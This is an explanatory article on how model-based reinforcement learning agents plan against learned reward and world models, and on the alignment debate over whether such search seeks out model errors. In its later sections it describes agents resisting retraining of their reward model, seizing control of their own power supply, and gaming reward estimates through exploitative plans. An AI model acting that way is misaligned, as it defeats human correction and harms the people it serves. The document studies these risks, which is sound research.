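# Planning against a learned reward model inside a learned world model

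## How an agent plans with learned models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. In model-based reinforcement learning, the program also learns to predict what its actions will lead to, and uses the predictions to decide what to do. The predictions serve as a simulation of its surroundings, so much of the trial and error can happen inside neural networks, with less wear on a real robot. Such programs have reached superhuman strength at Go and chess without being given the rules, and have mined diamonds in the video game Minecraft. They also interest people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A search for the plans that the learned models score highest could find good plans, but it could also find plans that score well only because the models are wrong.

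### Basic terms

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is everything it acts on. At time step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$, such as the position on a chessboard or the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. The agent takes an action $a_t$, the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$, which is a single number. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, gives an action for each state, or a probability for every available action. A problem with this structure is called a Markov decision process, "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

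An agent that always took the largest immediate reward would never give up a pawn for an attack. The quantity to maximize is therefore the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1, determines in practice how far ahead the agent looks. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) sets it to 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away still counts for about 5% as much as the same reward now. At 0.99, a common choice for robot simulations, the distant reward counts for less than 0.01% as much.

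### What the agent learns

A world model is a network that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. Feeding each prediction back in with another action produces a sequence of predicted states, called an imagined rollout because no action is taken in the real environment. In most current systems, an encoder network compresses each observation into a latent state, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and the world model predicts the next latent state rather than the next image. The latent state can also hold information from earlier observations. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, an agent that controls simulated bodies from camera images. In one of its tasks, a cart could move out of the frame, and the agent then needed information from earlier images to locate it.

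Designers disagree about what a latent state should contain. PlaNet learns its latent states by reconstructing the camera image from them. In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) instead train the latent state to predict the next latent state, the rewards and the values, because they argue that accurate long-range prediction of raw observations is hard and does not necessarily produce good control. But when Hafner and colleagues switched off their own agent's training signals one at a time, they found that its performance depended mostly on image reconstruction and much less on reward and value prediction.

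The reward model is a second network, which predicts the reward for a latent state or for an action taken in it. A third network, the value function, predicts the total return from a state onwards under a given policy. The world model and the reward model can learn from the agent's log, which records what happened next and what reward the agent received. The value function is harder to train because the full return isn't known until an episode ends, and the correct value changes whenever the policy does. It is usually trained by temporal-difference learning, where the target is one real reward plus the network's own discounted estimate for the next state, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$.

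Distribution shift is the difference between the inputs a network was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. It arises here whenever an agent evaluates behaviour unlike that in its logged data. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found that MuZero's world model became less accurate the more a policy differed from the one that had collected the data.

### Searching over action sequences

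The most direct way to choose an action with these parts is trajectory optimization. The planner considers sequences of actions up to some horizon $H$, predicts the outcome of each from the current state, adds up the predicted rewards and looks for the sequence with the highest total. When actions are continuous, such as the torque on a joint, it cannot try every sequence, so it samples some of them. The standard procedure is the cross-entropy method, which PlaNet implements as follows.

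1. Start with a bell curve for each action in the plan, with mean zero and variance one. PlaNet plans 12 actions ahead.
2. Draw 1,000 candidate action sequences from these curves.
3. Run each candidate through the world model from the current latent state, and add up the rewards that the reward model predicts on the way.
4. Keep the 100 candidates with the highest totals (the "elites") and refit the curves to them, so that the new mean is the elites' average and the new variance their spread.
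5. Go back to step 2 with the refitted curves, for ten rounds in all, and then take the mean of the first action's curve.

PlaNet evaluates 10,000 candidate plans, or 120,000 predicted steps, for each decision, which is practical only because it predicts entirely in latent space. Refitting the sampling distribution to the best candidates seems to help. A variant that took the best of 1,000 random sequences did worse on all six test tasks, though it also considered only a tenth as many candidates. PlaNet has no value function, so a plan's score includes only the rewards predicted for its twelve steps. But the agent repeats each chosen action several times. On the cart task it repeats each action eight times, so the plan covers 96 simulation steps.

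Other versions differ mostly in their settings and how they score plans. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a planner with 300 candidates and 30 rounds, and states that the method is not guaranteed to find the best plan and becomes harder to apply as the number of action dimensions grows. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) includes a cross-entropy planner with no reward model. This planner encodes an image of the goal and scores each plan by the squared distance between the predicted final latent state and the goal's latent state.

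The agent carries out only the first action or first few actions of its plan, observes the result, discards the rest of the plan and searches again. This is called model predictive control. Repeating the search lets the agent use fresh feedback from the environment to correct for the model's prediction errors, according to *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020). *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) describes shifting the old plan forward by one step and starting the next search from there. PlaNet instead resets its action distributions to zero mean at every step, so that the search does not get stuck near an old solution.

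Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is closely related to the cross-entropy method and also samples noisy action sequences and scores them. Instead of averaging the elite sequences equally and ignoring the rest, MPPI averages all the sequences, with weights that grow exponentially with the score. A sequence whose scaled score is one unit higher gets about 2.7 times the weight. Theodorou (2015) developed MPPI in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling*, using a graphics processor to simulate the sampled trajectories in parallel. *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation–Maximization* (2026) shows that the MPPI update is a case of expectation–maximization, a classical statistical algorithm, and derives convergence guarantees from that.

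TD-MPC2, the agent of Hansen and colleagues, combines MPPI with a value function. It looks only three steps ahead and scores a plan by

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h \hat r(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H),$$

where $z_h$ is the predicted latent state after $h$ steps, $\hat r$ is the reward model and $Q$ is a value function that takes the last action into account as well as the state. Everything after the third step is left to $Q$. A round has 512 candidates, of which the best 64 count, and there are six rounds (eight for bodies with 20 or more action dimensions). That makes about 9,200 predicted steps per decision, a small fraction of PlaNet's number. Of the 512 candidates, 24 come from a prior policy, a network that has learned to propose actions with a high $Q$; the prior policy is the distribution over actions from which a search starts. With one group of settings the agent handled 104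 simulated control tasks, among them running dogs and humanoids.

The horizon determines how much the planner relies on the world model and how much on the value function. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a bound on how far a planner of this type can fall short of the best policy. The bound has separate terms for error in the world model and error in the value function, and the value function's term shrinks as the horizon grows.

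### MuZero's tree search

Board games and most video games offer a short list of distinct moves, so a planner can build a tree of possible futures. DeepMind's AlphaZero did this for Go, chess and shogi with a perfect simulator of the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced the simulator with learned networks.

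MuZero uses three learned networks. The representation network turns the observations so far into a hidden state (MuZero's term for a latent state). The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state, so it serves as both world model and reward model. The prediction network takes a hidden state and returns a value and a prior policy, which gives a probability for each action. Training does not require a hidden state to resemble a board. The rules of play are also implicit. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root of the tree, where it can query the environment, and a search may continue past the end of the game, where the network should keep predicting the same value.

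Before each move MuZero runs a number of simulations, 800 in the board games and 50 in Atari. Every simulation starts at the root, which is the current position, and walks down the tree by picking at each node the action that maximizes

$$Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average return that earlier simulations predicted after taking action $a$ in hidden state $s$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $P(s,a)$ is the prior probability of the action, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The constants are $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19{,}652$. Because $c_2$ is so large, the final bracket grows only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 simulations.

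The second term is a bonus for actions with a high prior and few visits. At a node with 100 visits, an action with prior 0.6 and 80 visits has a bonus of about 0.09, while an action with prior 0.1 and no visits has a bonus of about 1.26. Since $Q$ cannot exceed 1, the search will choose the untried action over the first one for its next visit. If the untried action's prior were 0.001, its bonus would be 0.013, and the search would most likely not choose it. The prior therefore largely determines which futures the planner examines.

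When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the dynamics network computes one new hidden state and the prediction network evaluates it. The search then adds the discounted rewards predicted along the path to the value at the end, averages this total into the $Q$ of every action on the path, and increases each action's visit count by one. Each simulation therefore calls each network once.

MuZero draws its action with probability proportional to $N(s,a)^{1/T}$, where $N(s,a)$ is the action's visit count at the root and $T$ is a temperature. In the Atari runs, $T$ fell from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25 during training. Suppose three actions have 30, 15 and 5 visits. At $T=1$ their probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, and at $T=0.25$ the first action's probability rises to 94%.

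The same counts serve as a training target. For each recorded position, training runs the dynamics network five steps forward along the actions that MuZero really took and compares three predictions with the record:

- The predicted reward should match the reward that arrived.
- The predicted value should match the final result of a board game; in Atari the target is the real rewards over the next several steps plus the search's own value estimate after them.
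- The predicted policy should match the visit proportions from the search at that point.

The last target creates a loop in which search improves on the network's first guess, training moves that guess towards the search result, and the next search starts from a better prior. The visit counts can be interpreted as an approximate solution to an optimization problem with a penalty for moving away from the prior. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games, and its median score on 57 Atari games was about 20 times a human tester's.

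### Dreamer's training in imagination

The third method does not search when choosing an action. In *Dream to Control*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) kept PlaNet's world model but replaced its planner with two networks, an actor (the policy) and a value function, both trained on imagined rollouts. This first Dreamer averaged 823 across 20 control tasks after five million environment steps, compared with 332 for PlaNet. A later version, Dreamer 3, trains on imagined rollouts of 16 steps and succeeded on more than 150 tasks with one configuration. Hafner and colleagues write that it chooses its real actions by sampling from the actor "without lookahead".

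Dreamer 4 is the newest version of Dreamer that Hafner lists on his web page. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it for Minecraft on 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors. It did not interact with the game until its evaluation. In the first of three training phases, a world model with two billion parameters learned to predict video frames from mouse and keyboard actions. In the second, the developers attached a policy, which learned to copy the contractors' actions, and a reward model, which learned to predict the rewards in the recordings.

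The third phase is where optimization against the models takes place. The developers freeze the world model and the reward model, and also freeze a copy of the policy to serve as the prior. Starting from moments in the recordings, the live policy chooses actions, the world model predicts the consequences, the reward model scores them, and a new value function learns to estimate the rest. A running estimate of the return ties these together. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook survey, it is

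$$V_t^{\lambda} = \hat r_t + \gamma\left((1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda V_{t+1}^{\lambda}\right).$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the $\lambda$-return is one predicted reward plus the value function's estimate. At $\lambda = 1$, it is the sum of all the predicted rewards in the rollout plus the value function's estimate at the end. The survey's sample code uses 0.95, which gives the rollout heavy weight.

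Dreamer 4 then compares this estimate with the value function's prediction for that state. Training makes an action more likely if it did at least as well as predicted and less likely if it did worse, regardless of the size of the difference. A further term penalizes the policy for moving away from the frozen prior, as measured by KL divergence, which gives the difference between two probability distributions in nats (units of information). This penalty has a weight of 0.3, and Hafner and colleagues say it is meant to hold the policy to reasonable behaviour.

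In 1,000 test episodes of 60 minutes each, the agent crafted an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. The diamond result is better than it appears, because finding one takes an experienced human player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. No earlier agent trained only on recordings had found one.

When Dreamer acts, its policy network outputs an action without searching for a better one. The policy is optimized for high predicted reward only during training, and the effects of that optimization are stored in its weights. PlaNet has no policy network and instead searches for actions with high predicted reward at every step, starting from the agent's actual state. MuZero searches before each move and also trains its policy on the results. Lin and colleagues point out that training in imagination reduces computation at decision time, while online planning adapts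 better to changes but needs a lot of computation when states or actions have many dimensions.

### Where the rewards come from

All of these agents except the goal-picture planner optimize a predicted reward, and in the main results the environment supplies the score they learn to predict. In MuZero's board games the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and in Atari it is the points on the screen. TD-MPC2 and Dreamer 3 learned from the scores built into standard benchmarks. Dreamer 4's developers converted game events logged with recordings of human play into rewards of 0 or 1 for 20 tasks, without anyone rating the play.

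The alignment worry concerns reward models trained on human judgements. No program can compute whether an assistant's answer was honest or whether a robot tidied the kitchen the way its owner wanted, so developers collect people's judgements, often as choices between two examples of behaviour, and train a network to predict them. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) describes a planner that runs the cross-entropy method over a learned world model and a human-trained reward model of this kind. It ranks the candidates by total predicted reward, refits to the elites and executes one action before replanning. This is the same loop as PlaNet's, except for the source of the reward labels. Hansen and colleagues also list human preferences among the signals that could replace TD-MPC2's reward, though they call large-scale pretraining on such signals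 an open problem.

The source of the reward labels also affects how prediction errors are discovered. If MuZero overrates a position during training, it plays on, loses, and the loss goes into its training data. When a reward model is trained on human judgements, the environment provides no reward to check its scores against, so correcting an inflated score requires another human judgement. Dreamer 4 had labels from Minecraft but trained without interacting with the game, so an action that its models overrated in imagination could stay overrated until the agent played the real game.

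## The case that planning searches for the models' errors

A reward model that overrates one situation in a thousand does little damage if the agent seldom gets into that situation. Planning makes the agent more likely to get into it, because the planner compares many possible futures and acts on the one with the highest score. A single badly overrated plan among 10,000 candidates can decide what the agent does. People who worry about this expect better search to make it worse, because a better search finds more high-scoring plans, including those scored high by mistake.

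### Three errors in one score

Take a planner like TD-MPC2's, which adds up the predicted rewards for $H$ steps and then adds the value function's estimate for the last state. Let $\hat J$ be that score and $J$ the return that the plan would really bring. The world model predicts the state $\hat z_h$ after $h$ steps, and the real state would be $z_h$. The error $e = \hat J - J$ then splits exactly into three parts:

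$$\begin{aligned}
e ={}& \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\big[\hat r(\hat z_h,a_h)-r(\hat z_h,a_h)\big] && \text{(reward model)}\\
&+ \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\big[r(\hat z_h,a_h)-r(z_h,a_h)\big]+\gamma^H\big[V(\hat z_H)-V(z_H)\big] && \text{(world model)}\\
&+ \gamma^H\big[\hat V(\hat z_H)-V(\hat z_H)\big] && \text{(value function)}
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the reward model's error on the predicted states. The second line is the error from predicting the wrong states, which would remain even if the agent scored those states perfectly. The third line is the value function's error on the state where the plan stops.

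Suppose a household robot has to bring a tray of cups to a table. Carrying the tray is worth 8, and the models score that plan at 8.2. Shoving it along the floor is worth only 3, but the reward model adds 3 because the final camera view looks like a delivered tray, the world model adds 2 because it predicts that the cups stay upright, and the value function adds 1. The total is 9, so the robot shoves the tray. None of the three errors alone would have raised that plan's score above 8.2.

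The same arithmetic holds in general. If the planner picks plan $p$ although plan $b$ is better, then $\hat J(p) \ge \hat J(b)$, and so

$$J(b) - J(p) \le e(p) - e(b).$$

When the planner passes over a better plan, it has overestimated its chosen plan's reward, relative to the better plan's, by at least the reward it loses. An error that is the same for every plan cancels out. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) therefore bases its theory of planning against learned rewards on how much the error varies across the plans being compared.

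*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the predicted return of each executed plan, including the value function's estimate, with the return the agent then received. The predictions were too high for every planner, by 2.05 to 2.19 at a horizon of 10 steps and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. Some overestimation was expected, because the value function had learned from a target that leans towards good outcomes. The overestimates were about as large for gradient-based planners as for sampling planners, and the paper found no evidence that combining the two methods exploits the model more than sampling does. This is only mild evidence against the worry that planning exploits the models' errors, because all the planners maximized the same score and could all have exploited the same errors.

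World-model error also grows faster with the planning horizon than reward-model error. If every step adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the distance between the predicted and the real state, and nothing magnifies that distance, it is at most $h\varepsilon$ after $h$ steps. Those distances sum to at most $66\varepsilon$ over PlaNet's 12 steps and $276\varepsilon$ over 24 steps, about four times as much, while the bound on the reward model's own total error only doubles. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same pattern, with quadratic growth for the world model and linear growth for the reward model.

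Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, bound the gap for a fixed policy that runs forever, with no value function:

$$|\hat J - J| \le \frac{\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{k L_r\,\varepsilon_w}{(1-\gamma)(1-k L_f)}, \qquad k = \gamma(1+L_\pi).$$

Here $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_w$ are the largest one-step errors of the reward model and the world model. The constants $L_r$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ limit how sharply the reward, the next state and the policy's action can change when their inputs change. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $L_r = 1$ and $L_f = L_\pi = 0.5$, the coefficients are 10 for reward error and about 42 for world-model error. At $\gamma = 0.99$ they are 100 and about 577. The bound holds only if $k L_f$ is below 1, which rules out many systems where small differences grow, such as a pole about to topple.

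The bound is usually much larger than the real gap. Timor and colleagues tested it on 525 simulated set-ups, and the median gap was about one sixty-fifth of the bound. In the most extreme cases, the gap came within a tenth of a percent of the bound. These results are for given policies, but a planner selects its behaviour by predicted score, so the median may be a poor guide to the gap a planner would encounter.

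### The optimizer's curse

The models don't have to err upward on average for the chosen plan to be overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved this for business decisions, in which analysts estimate the value of each option and recommend the highest. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ an unbiased estimate of it, meaning that its error averages zero. Call the option with the highest estimate $w$, for winner, and the option that is truly best $b$. Then

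$$V_w - \mu_w \;\ge\; V_w - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b.$$

The first step holds because $b$ is at least as good as $w$, and the second because $w$ has the higher estimate. The last expression averages zero, so the first averages at least zero, which means that the winner's estimate is, on average, either correct or too high.

Suppose two plans both have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The expected average of the two errors is zero and the expected distance between them is $2/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 1.13$, so the plan with the higher estimate is overestimated by half of that, about 0.56, on average.

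For more plans, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a general formula. If the $n$ errors are independent with density $f$ and cumulative distribution $F$, the expected error of the winning plan is $\int v\, n F(v)^{n-1} f(v)\, dv$. The table applies this formula to normal errors and to two variations, all with mean zero and standard deviation 1.

| Plans compared | Independent normal errors | Normal errors, correlation 0.75 | Independent heavy-tailed errors |
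|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 5.53 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 13.9 |

With normal errors, the winner's expected error grows slowly with the number of plans. The approximation $(0.2069 \ln\ln n + 0.942)^4$, from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, gives about 5.7 for 100 million plans. All the plans in this example are equally good, so the agent loses nothing by choosing the winner and only gets less than its models predicted.

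The loss comes when plans differ in quality and the models are less accurate about some of them. Suppose a planner is choosing between one familiar plan worth 3, which the models score exactly right, and some unfamiliar plans worth 0, whose estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The planner picks an unfamiliar plan about 1% of the time when there are 10 of them, 13% when there are 100, and 74% when there are 1,000. Learned models plausibly do err more on unfamiliar plans, as He and colleagues found with MuZero's world model.

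A clear difference in quality among the options reduces the optimizer's curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. They considered three options with true values $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$. Smith and Winkler (2007) reported in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* that a mistake in their simulation had made the expected overestimate shrink too fast as $\Delta$ grew. The corrected overestimate is 0.54 instead of 0.22 for $\Delta = 1$, and 0.21 instead of 0.05 for $\Delta = 2$.

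Correlation between the errors also reduces the overestimate. Smith and Winkler's example has two equally good options whose estimates are either too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner's value is usually overestimated. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and both are too low the other half, so the winner's estimate is right on average. For normal errors with the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair, the overestimate shrinks by the factor $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which is why the third column of the table is half the second.

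A thousand small variations on one action sequence lead to similar predicted states, and the networks tend to make similar mistakes about them, so a planner choosing among them has far fewer than a thousand independent chances to find an overrated plan. But these shared errors can also work against the agent. If the networks overrate a whole region of plans, many of the elites in a cross-entropy search will come from it, and the next round will draw most of its samples there.

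When errors are heavy-tailed, the winner's expected error no longer grows slowly with the number of plans. The last column uses a Pareto distribution with exponent 3, in which the chance of an error larger than $x$ falls roughly as $1/x^3$, so most errors are small and a few are enormous. The winner's expected error is lower than in the normal case with two plans, but more than four times as high as in the normal case with 1,000. Which column describes a learned model depends on how large its errors are on its worst inputs, and average accuracy on test data reveals little about that.

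More computation doesn't average the errors away either. A frozen reward model gives the same state and action the same wrong score every time, so its error is a bias. Timor and colleagues prove that no amount of averaging removes a bias that distorts the training signal. They also show that zero-mean reward noise leaves REINFORCE, a common policy-training method, correct on average, and that more rollouts reduce the extra variance, but this assumes fresh noise each time.

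### The worst arrangement of errors

The optimizer's curse treats errors as luck. Bakshi and Bose ask instead how bad things can get when only the size of the errors is known. Their planner draws $N$ plans from a starting distribution $q$ and then shifts weight towards those with high scores, which gives a new distribution $p$. If $\hat\Delta$ is the gain in average return that the models predict from this shift and $\Delta$ is the true gain, then

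$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \sigma_e \sqrt{\chi^2(p\,\|\,q)},$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the error across the $N$ plans and $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the weights have moved. For a planner that puts all its weight on the best of $N$ plans, the square root equals $\sqrt{N-1}$, or about 16 for 256 plans.

If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 256 plans scores about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. A real gain is then guaranteed only if the spread of the errors is below roughly 18% of the spread of the scores. With 10,000 plans, the limit falls to about 4%. Bakshi and Bose prove that the guarantee for this kind of hard selection keeps getting worse as the number of samples grows. A milder guarantee based on KL divergence holds when the errors have thin tails but fails when the tails are heavy.

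The bound is reached when the error is concentrated on the one plan that wins. Random error is unlikely to be distributed this way. But if a model overrates any one plan by enough, that plan wins, so a model with one sharp flaw comes close to this case once the search samples the overrated plan.

Bakshi and Bose also work out when harder search starts to hurt. In MPPI, sharpening the exponential weights raises the weighted average of the plans' true returns as long as predicted and true return are positively correlated among the plans that currently carry weight, and lowers it once that correlation turns negative. The correlation can turn negative even when the reward model ranks ordinary candidates well, because a hard search puts nearly all the weight on a few top-scoring plans.

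### Plans that nobody has tried

The errors described so far lower the agent's return. Alignment researchers have argued that errors could have much worse consequences, and one version of the argument makes generous assumptions to isolate the problem. Suppose a perfect reward signal exists but takes a lot of work to produce, perhaps because people have to think hard about each outcome. Developers train a reward model to imitate it, and they keep training that model while the agent learns. Suppose also that the agent optimizes the reward model's output and has learned no other goal. If the reward model were exact, the agent would do what the perfect signal rewards. In practice, the reward model will be wrong about some situations unlike its training data.

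On this argument, planning against a learned reward model is like adjusting the pixels of an image until a classifier is as confident as possible that it shows a dog. The result is usually a strange texture, not a dog. There are so many possible images, and so few resemble the training photographs, that some odd image very likely scores higher than every real dog. The same reasoning applies to plans, because the space of possible plans is also enormous. An agent with direct access to its reward model could even run the same procedure on it, finding the states with the highest scores and then looking for actions that lead there.

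Continued training, the usual answer to this problem, can correct exploits that the agent finds by trying them. When the agent does something strange and gets an inflated score, people label the result as bad and the reward model improves. But an agent with a good world model can find an exploit by planning, before trying it, and if the first real attempt is catastrophic, the label comes too late. The agent may also predict that people will retrain the reward model. If the current reward model scores that outcome as bad, plans that prevent the retraining score higher.

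This argument depends on the two models being wrong in different places. A plan that exploits errors in the world model tends to fail clumsily, as when a robot predicts that cups will stay upright and they fall. Replanning catches some of these failures, because the next observation differs from the prediction. A plan that exploits errors in the reward model can go exactly as predicted and still produce an outcome that people would hate, and no later observation contradicts the score. So the dangerous case is an accurate world model combined with a flawed reward model. Catastrophe also requires that the agent can reach such outcomes, and it's far from clear how bad the top-scoring ones would be. People who make the argument accept that more capable reward models might be robust enough, and they also have doubts about the remedies.

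### Searching against a grader

Another argument is that the design is at fault. Many proposals for aligned AI pair an actor, which proposes plans, with a grader, which evaluates them, and train or build the actor to get the highest grade it can. Such an actor searches for any plan the grader scores highly, whether the plan is good or just fools the grader.

In a thought experiment, one child cares about working hard, and another cares only about doing what his mother would rate as hard work. They behave alike while they are young. As the second child gets cleverer, he notices quirks in his mother's ratings, such as that she rates an afternoon more highly if it involves a teacher she likes, and he starts to arrange his afternoons accordingly. The first child has no reason to look for such quirks.

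The argument holds even if the grader is a mathematical function from action sequences to expected diamonds, which the actor can't tamper with. An actor that maximizes this function would still select plans on which the function is wrong. The argument applies equally to goals such as growing flowers or moving a strawberry, so the complexity of human values isn't the cause.

The extreme case is an agent that evaluates every possible plan and executes the one with the highest score, an idealization that theorists call argmax. Considering more plans can make the agent's choice worse, because it can ignore a bad plan only if the evaluation scores that plan lower. With long plans and a rich set of actions, some plans will break the evaluation. Suppose the score comes from simulated people who study each plan for thousands of years and then report how many diamonds it makes. Some plan will contain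 a sequence of messages that would confuse those people into reporting a huge number, and an argmax agent will find it because it evaluates every plan.

Making the grader smarter along with the actor may not help. Checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but that advantage shrinks when the actor has information about how the grader works and optimizes its plans to get past it.

It is unclear how far this applies to real planners. A 12-step plan for a robot with six joints contains 72 numbers. With only ten possible values for each number, there are $10^{72}$ plans, and PlaNet evaluates 10,000. No actual system comes near argmax, so the effect depends on which small part of the space the planner samples and how far it moves towards high scores. Even the critics who call argmax a trap accept that a person choosing among three research projects suffers only a mild form of the optimizer's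 curse, and some of them think an agent could avoid the severe form.

Posts on alignment forums put the same idea more bluntly. They argue that the planning module acts as the attacker, in reply to sceptics who ask where an attacker would come from when nothing inside the AI system is malicious. In an agent like MuZero, the tree search, policy network and world model together search for the action with the highest predicted value, so if the value function has flaws, they also search for those flaws. The planner runs an optimizer on the value function's output, just as researchers run one on an image classifier's output to find adversarial examples. On this view, a language model that only predicts text has no such module, so it needs protection mainly from its users.

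According to the forum argument, training may also fail to remove the problem. Suppose the search finds a new flaw in the value function every hundred training steps. For the next fifty steps the agent gets inflated scores, and training reinforces whatever led it to the flaw. Then human labels arrive and correct the value function. The correction changes the value function's weights, but nothing penalizes the tendency to try odd plans. When deployed, the agent still searches as widely as before, and it meets situations that training didn't cover, where nobody has corrected the value function's flaws. Other researchers reply that an agent would have little reason to look for such flaws.

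### When the objective itself is wrong

People often confuse this worry with a different one. In 2022 the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed an agent that plans with a world model to minimize an "intrinsic cost", a fixed module of built-in drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, with a trained critic that predicts later costs. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that such an agent could be dangerous even if every part works as designed. If hunger means a low battery, and the agent predicts that people might not recharge it, then plans that give it control over its own power supply score well. The models make no error in this case, because such a plan would keep the battery full.

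Byrnes then tries to make the proposal's vague remarks about social drives concrete. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy, whether a human is praising the robot and whether a human is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the developers then freeze it and put it in the cost module. If the robot strapped people into beds and kept them on heroin drips until, delirious, they thanked it over and over, the frames would show company, joy and praise, and no pain, so they would score close to the maximum.

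One way to tell the two worries apart is to ask whether the human raters, applying the same questions to the same frames, would give the same scores as the network. In the heroin case they quite possibly would. If so, the fault lies in the questions, and $e$ in the decomposition above is zero, because $J$ measures the reward that the developers specified, not what they wanted. In another of Byrnes's examples, the raters would disagree with the network. An agent that enjoys films of happy people starts editing its own and finds that certain textures push the score far beyond anything in real footage. This is model exploitation, and Byrnes says the same can happen to the critic when the agent considers plans unlike anything in its history.

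The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Limits on search or better estimates of uncertainty might keep an agent away from the film textures. More accurate models would also help with the textures, but in the heroin case they would only make the agent better at carrying out the plan.

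## The case that a planner need not work against its own models

Two groups reject the conclusion that a planner seeks out its models' errors, for largely different reasons. Some alignment researchers, including some who warn strongly against agents built to maximize a grade, argue that it depends on what the agent is aiming at. Their motivation argument is that an agent that aims at an outcome has no reason to look for flaws in its own estimate of that outcome. Engineers who build planning agents make a more practical correction argument. When a planner acts on an error, the real result exposes the error, the agent learns from it, and the next plan is better.

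### Aiming at the outcome

In the thought experiment about the two children, the child who cares about working hard also makes predictions and compares plans. In a longer version of the story, his friends at school are talking about Fortnite. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream through his maths class and learn less, so he brings up a homework problem as an excuse to walk away. He uses the prediction only to decide what to do. The child who wants a high rating would write odd symbols on a blackboard and tilt his head at 63 degrees if that made his model of his mother return a rating of ten million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

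On this view, evaluating plans is therefore harmless in itself. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is evaluating plans. He would run into trouble only if his whole goal were to find the plan he would rate as most fun, since that plan might then get its high rating because of some quirk of his judgement.

The same researchers conclude that an aligned agent doesn't need an evaluation that is right about every possible plan. They describe a value as a learned influence on decisions. A person's fondness for candy, for example, might consist of thousands of small reactions, such as reaching for candy when they see it or thinking about where to get some when they are hungry. The person could lose many of these reactions and still like candy. Similarly, a student slightly keener on grades and one slightly keener on learning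 will probably both do well at school. But a search through every possible stimulus for the one that excited the candy reactions most would probably not find candy.

The argument is stronger for agents that can predict the effects of their own thinking. Suppose an agent that aims to make diamonds considers running an enormous search for the plan with the highest predicted number of diamonds. It can predict that the search would probably select a plan that exploits errors in its estimates and yields few real diamonds. It therefore rates the search as a poor plan and works on its manufacturing methods instead.

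It is unclear how much of this protection comes from motivation. One rough sketch of such an agent starts with an empty plan, draws five modifications from a generative model and adopts the first one that raises the predicted number of diamonds. It repeats this until no draw helps. This agent is still optimizing its own estimate. It avoids strange plans because it draws few modifications and the generative model proposes sensible ones.

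Supporters of the argument accept that their agent can make mistakes. The hard-working child might read some popular neuroscience, overestimate what surgery can do for concentration, and die when he asks a friend to operate on him. He did not search for that error, but he still chose the plan because his world model was wrong. The motivation argument rules out a deliberate search for errors, but not the ordinary optimizer's curse.

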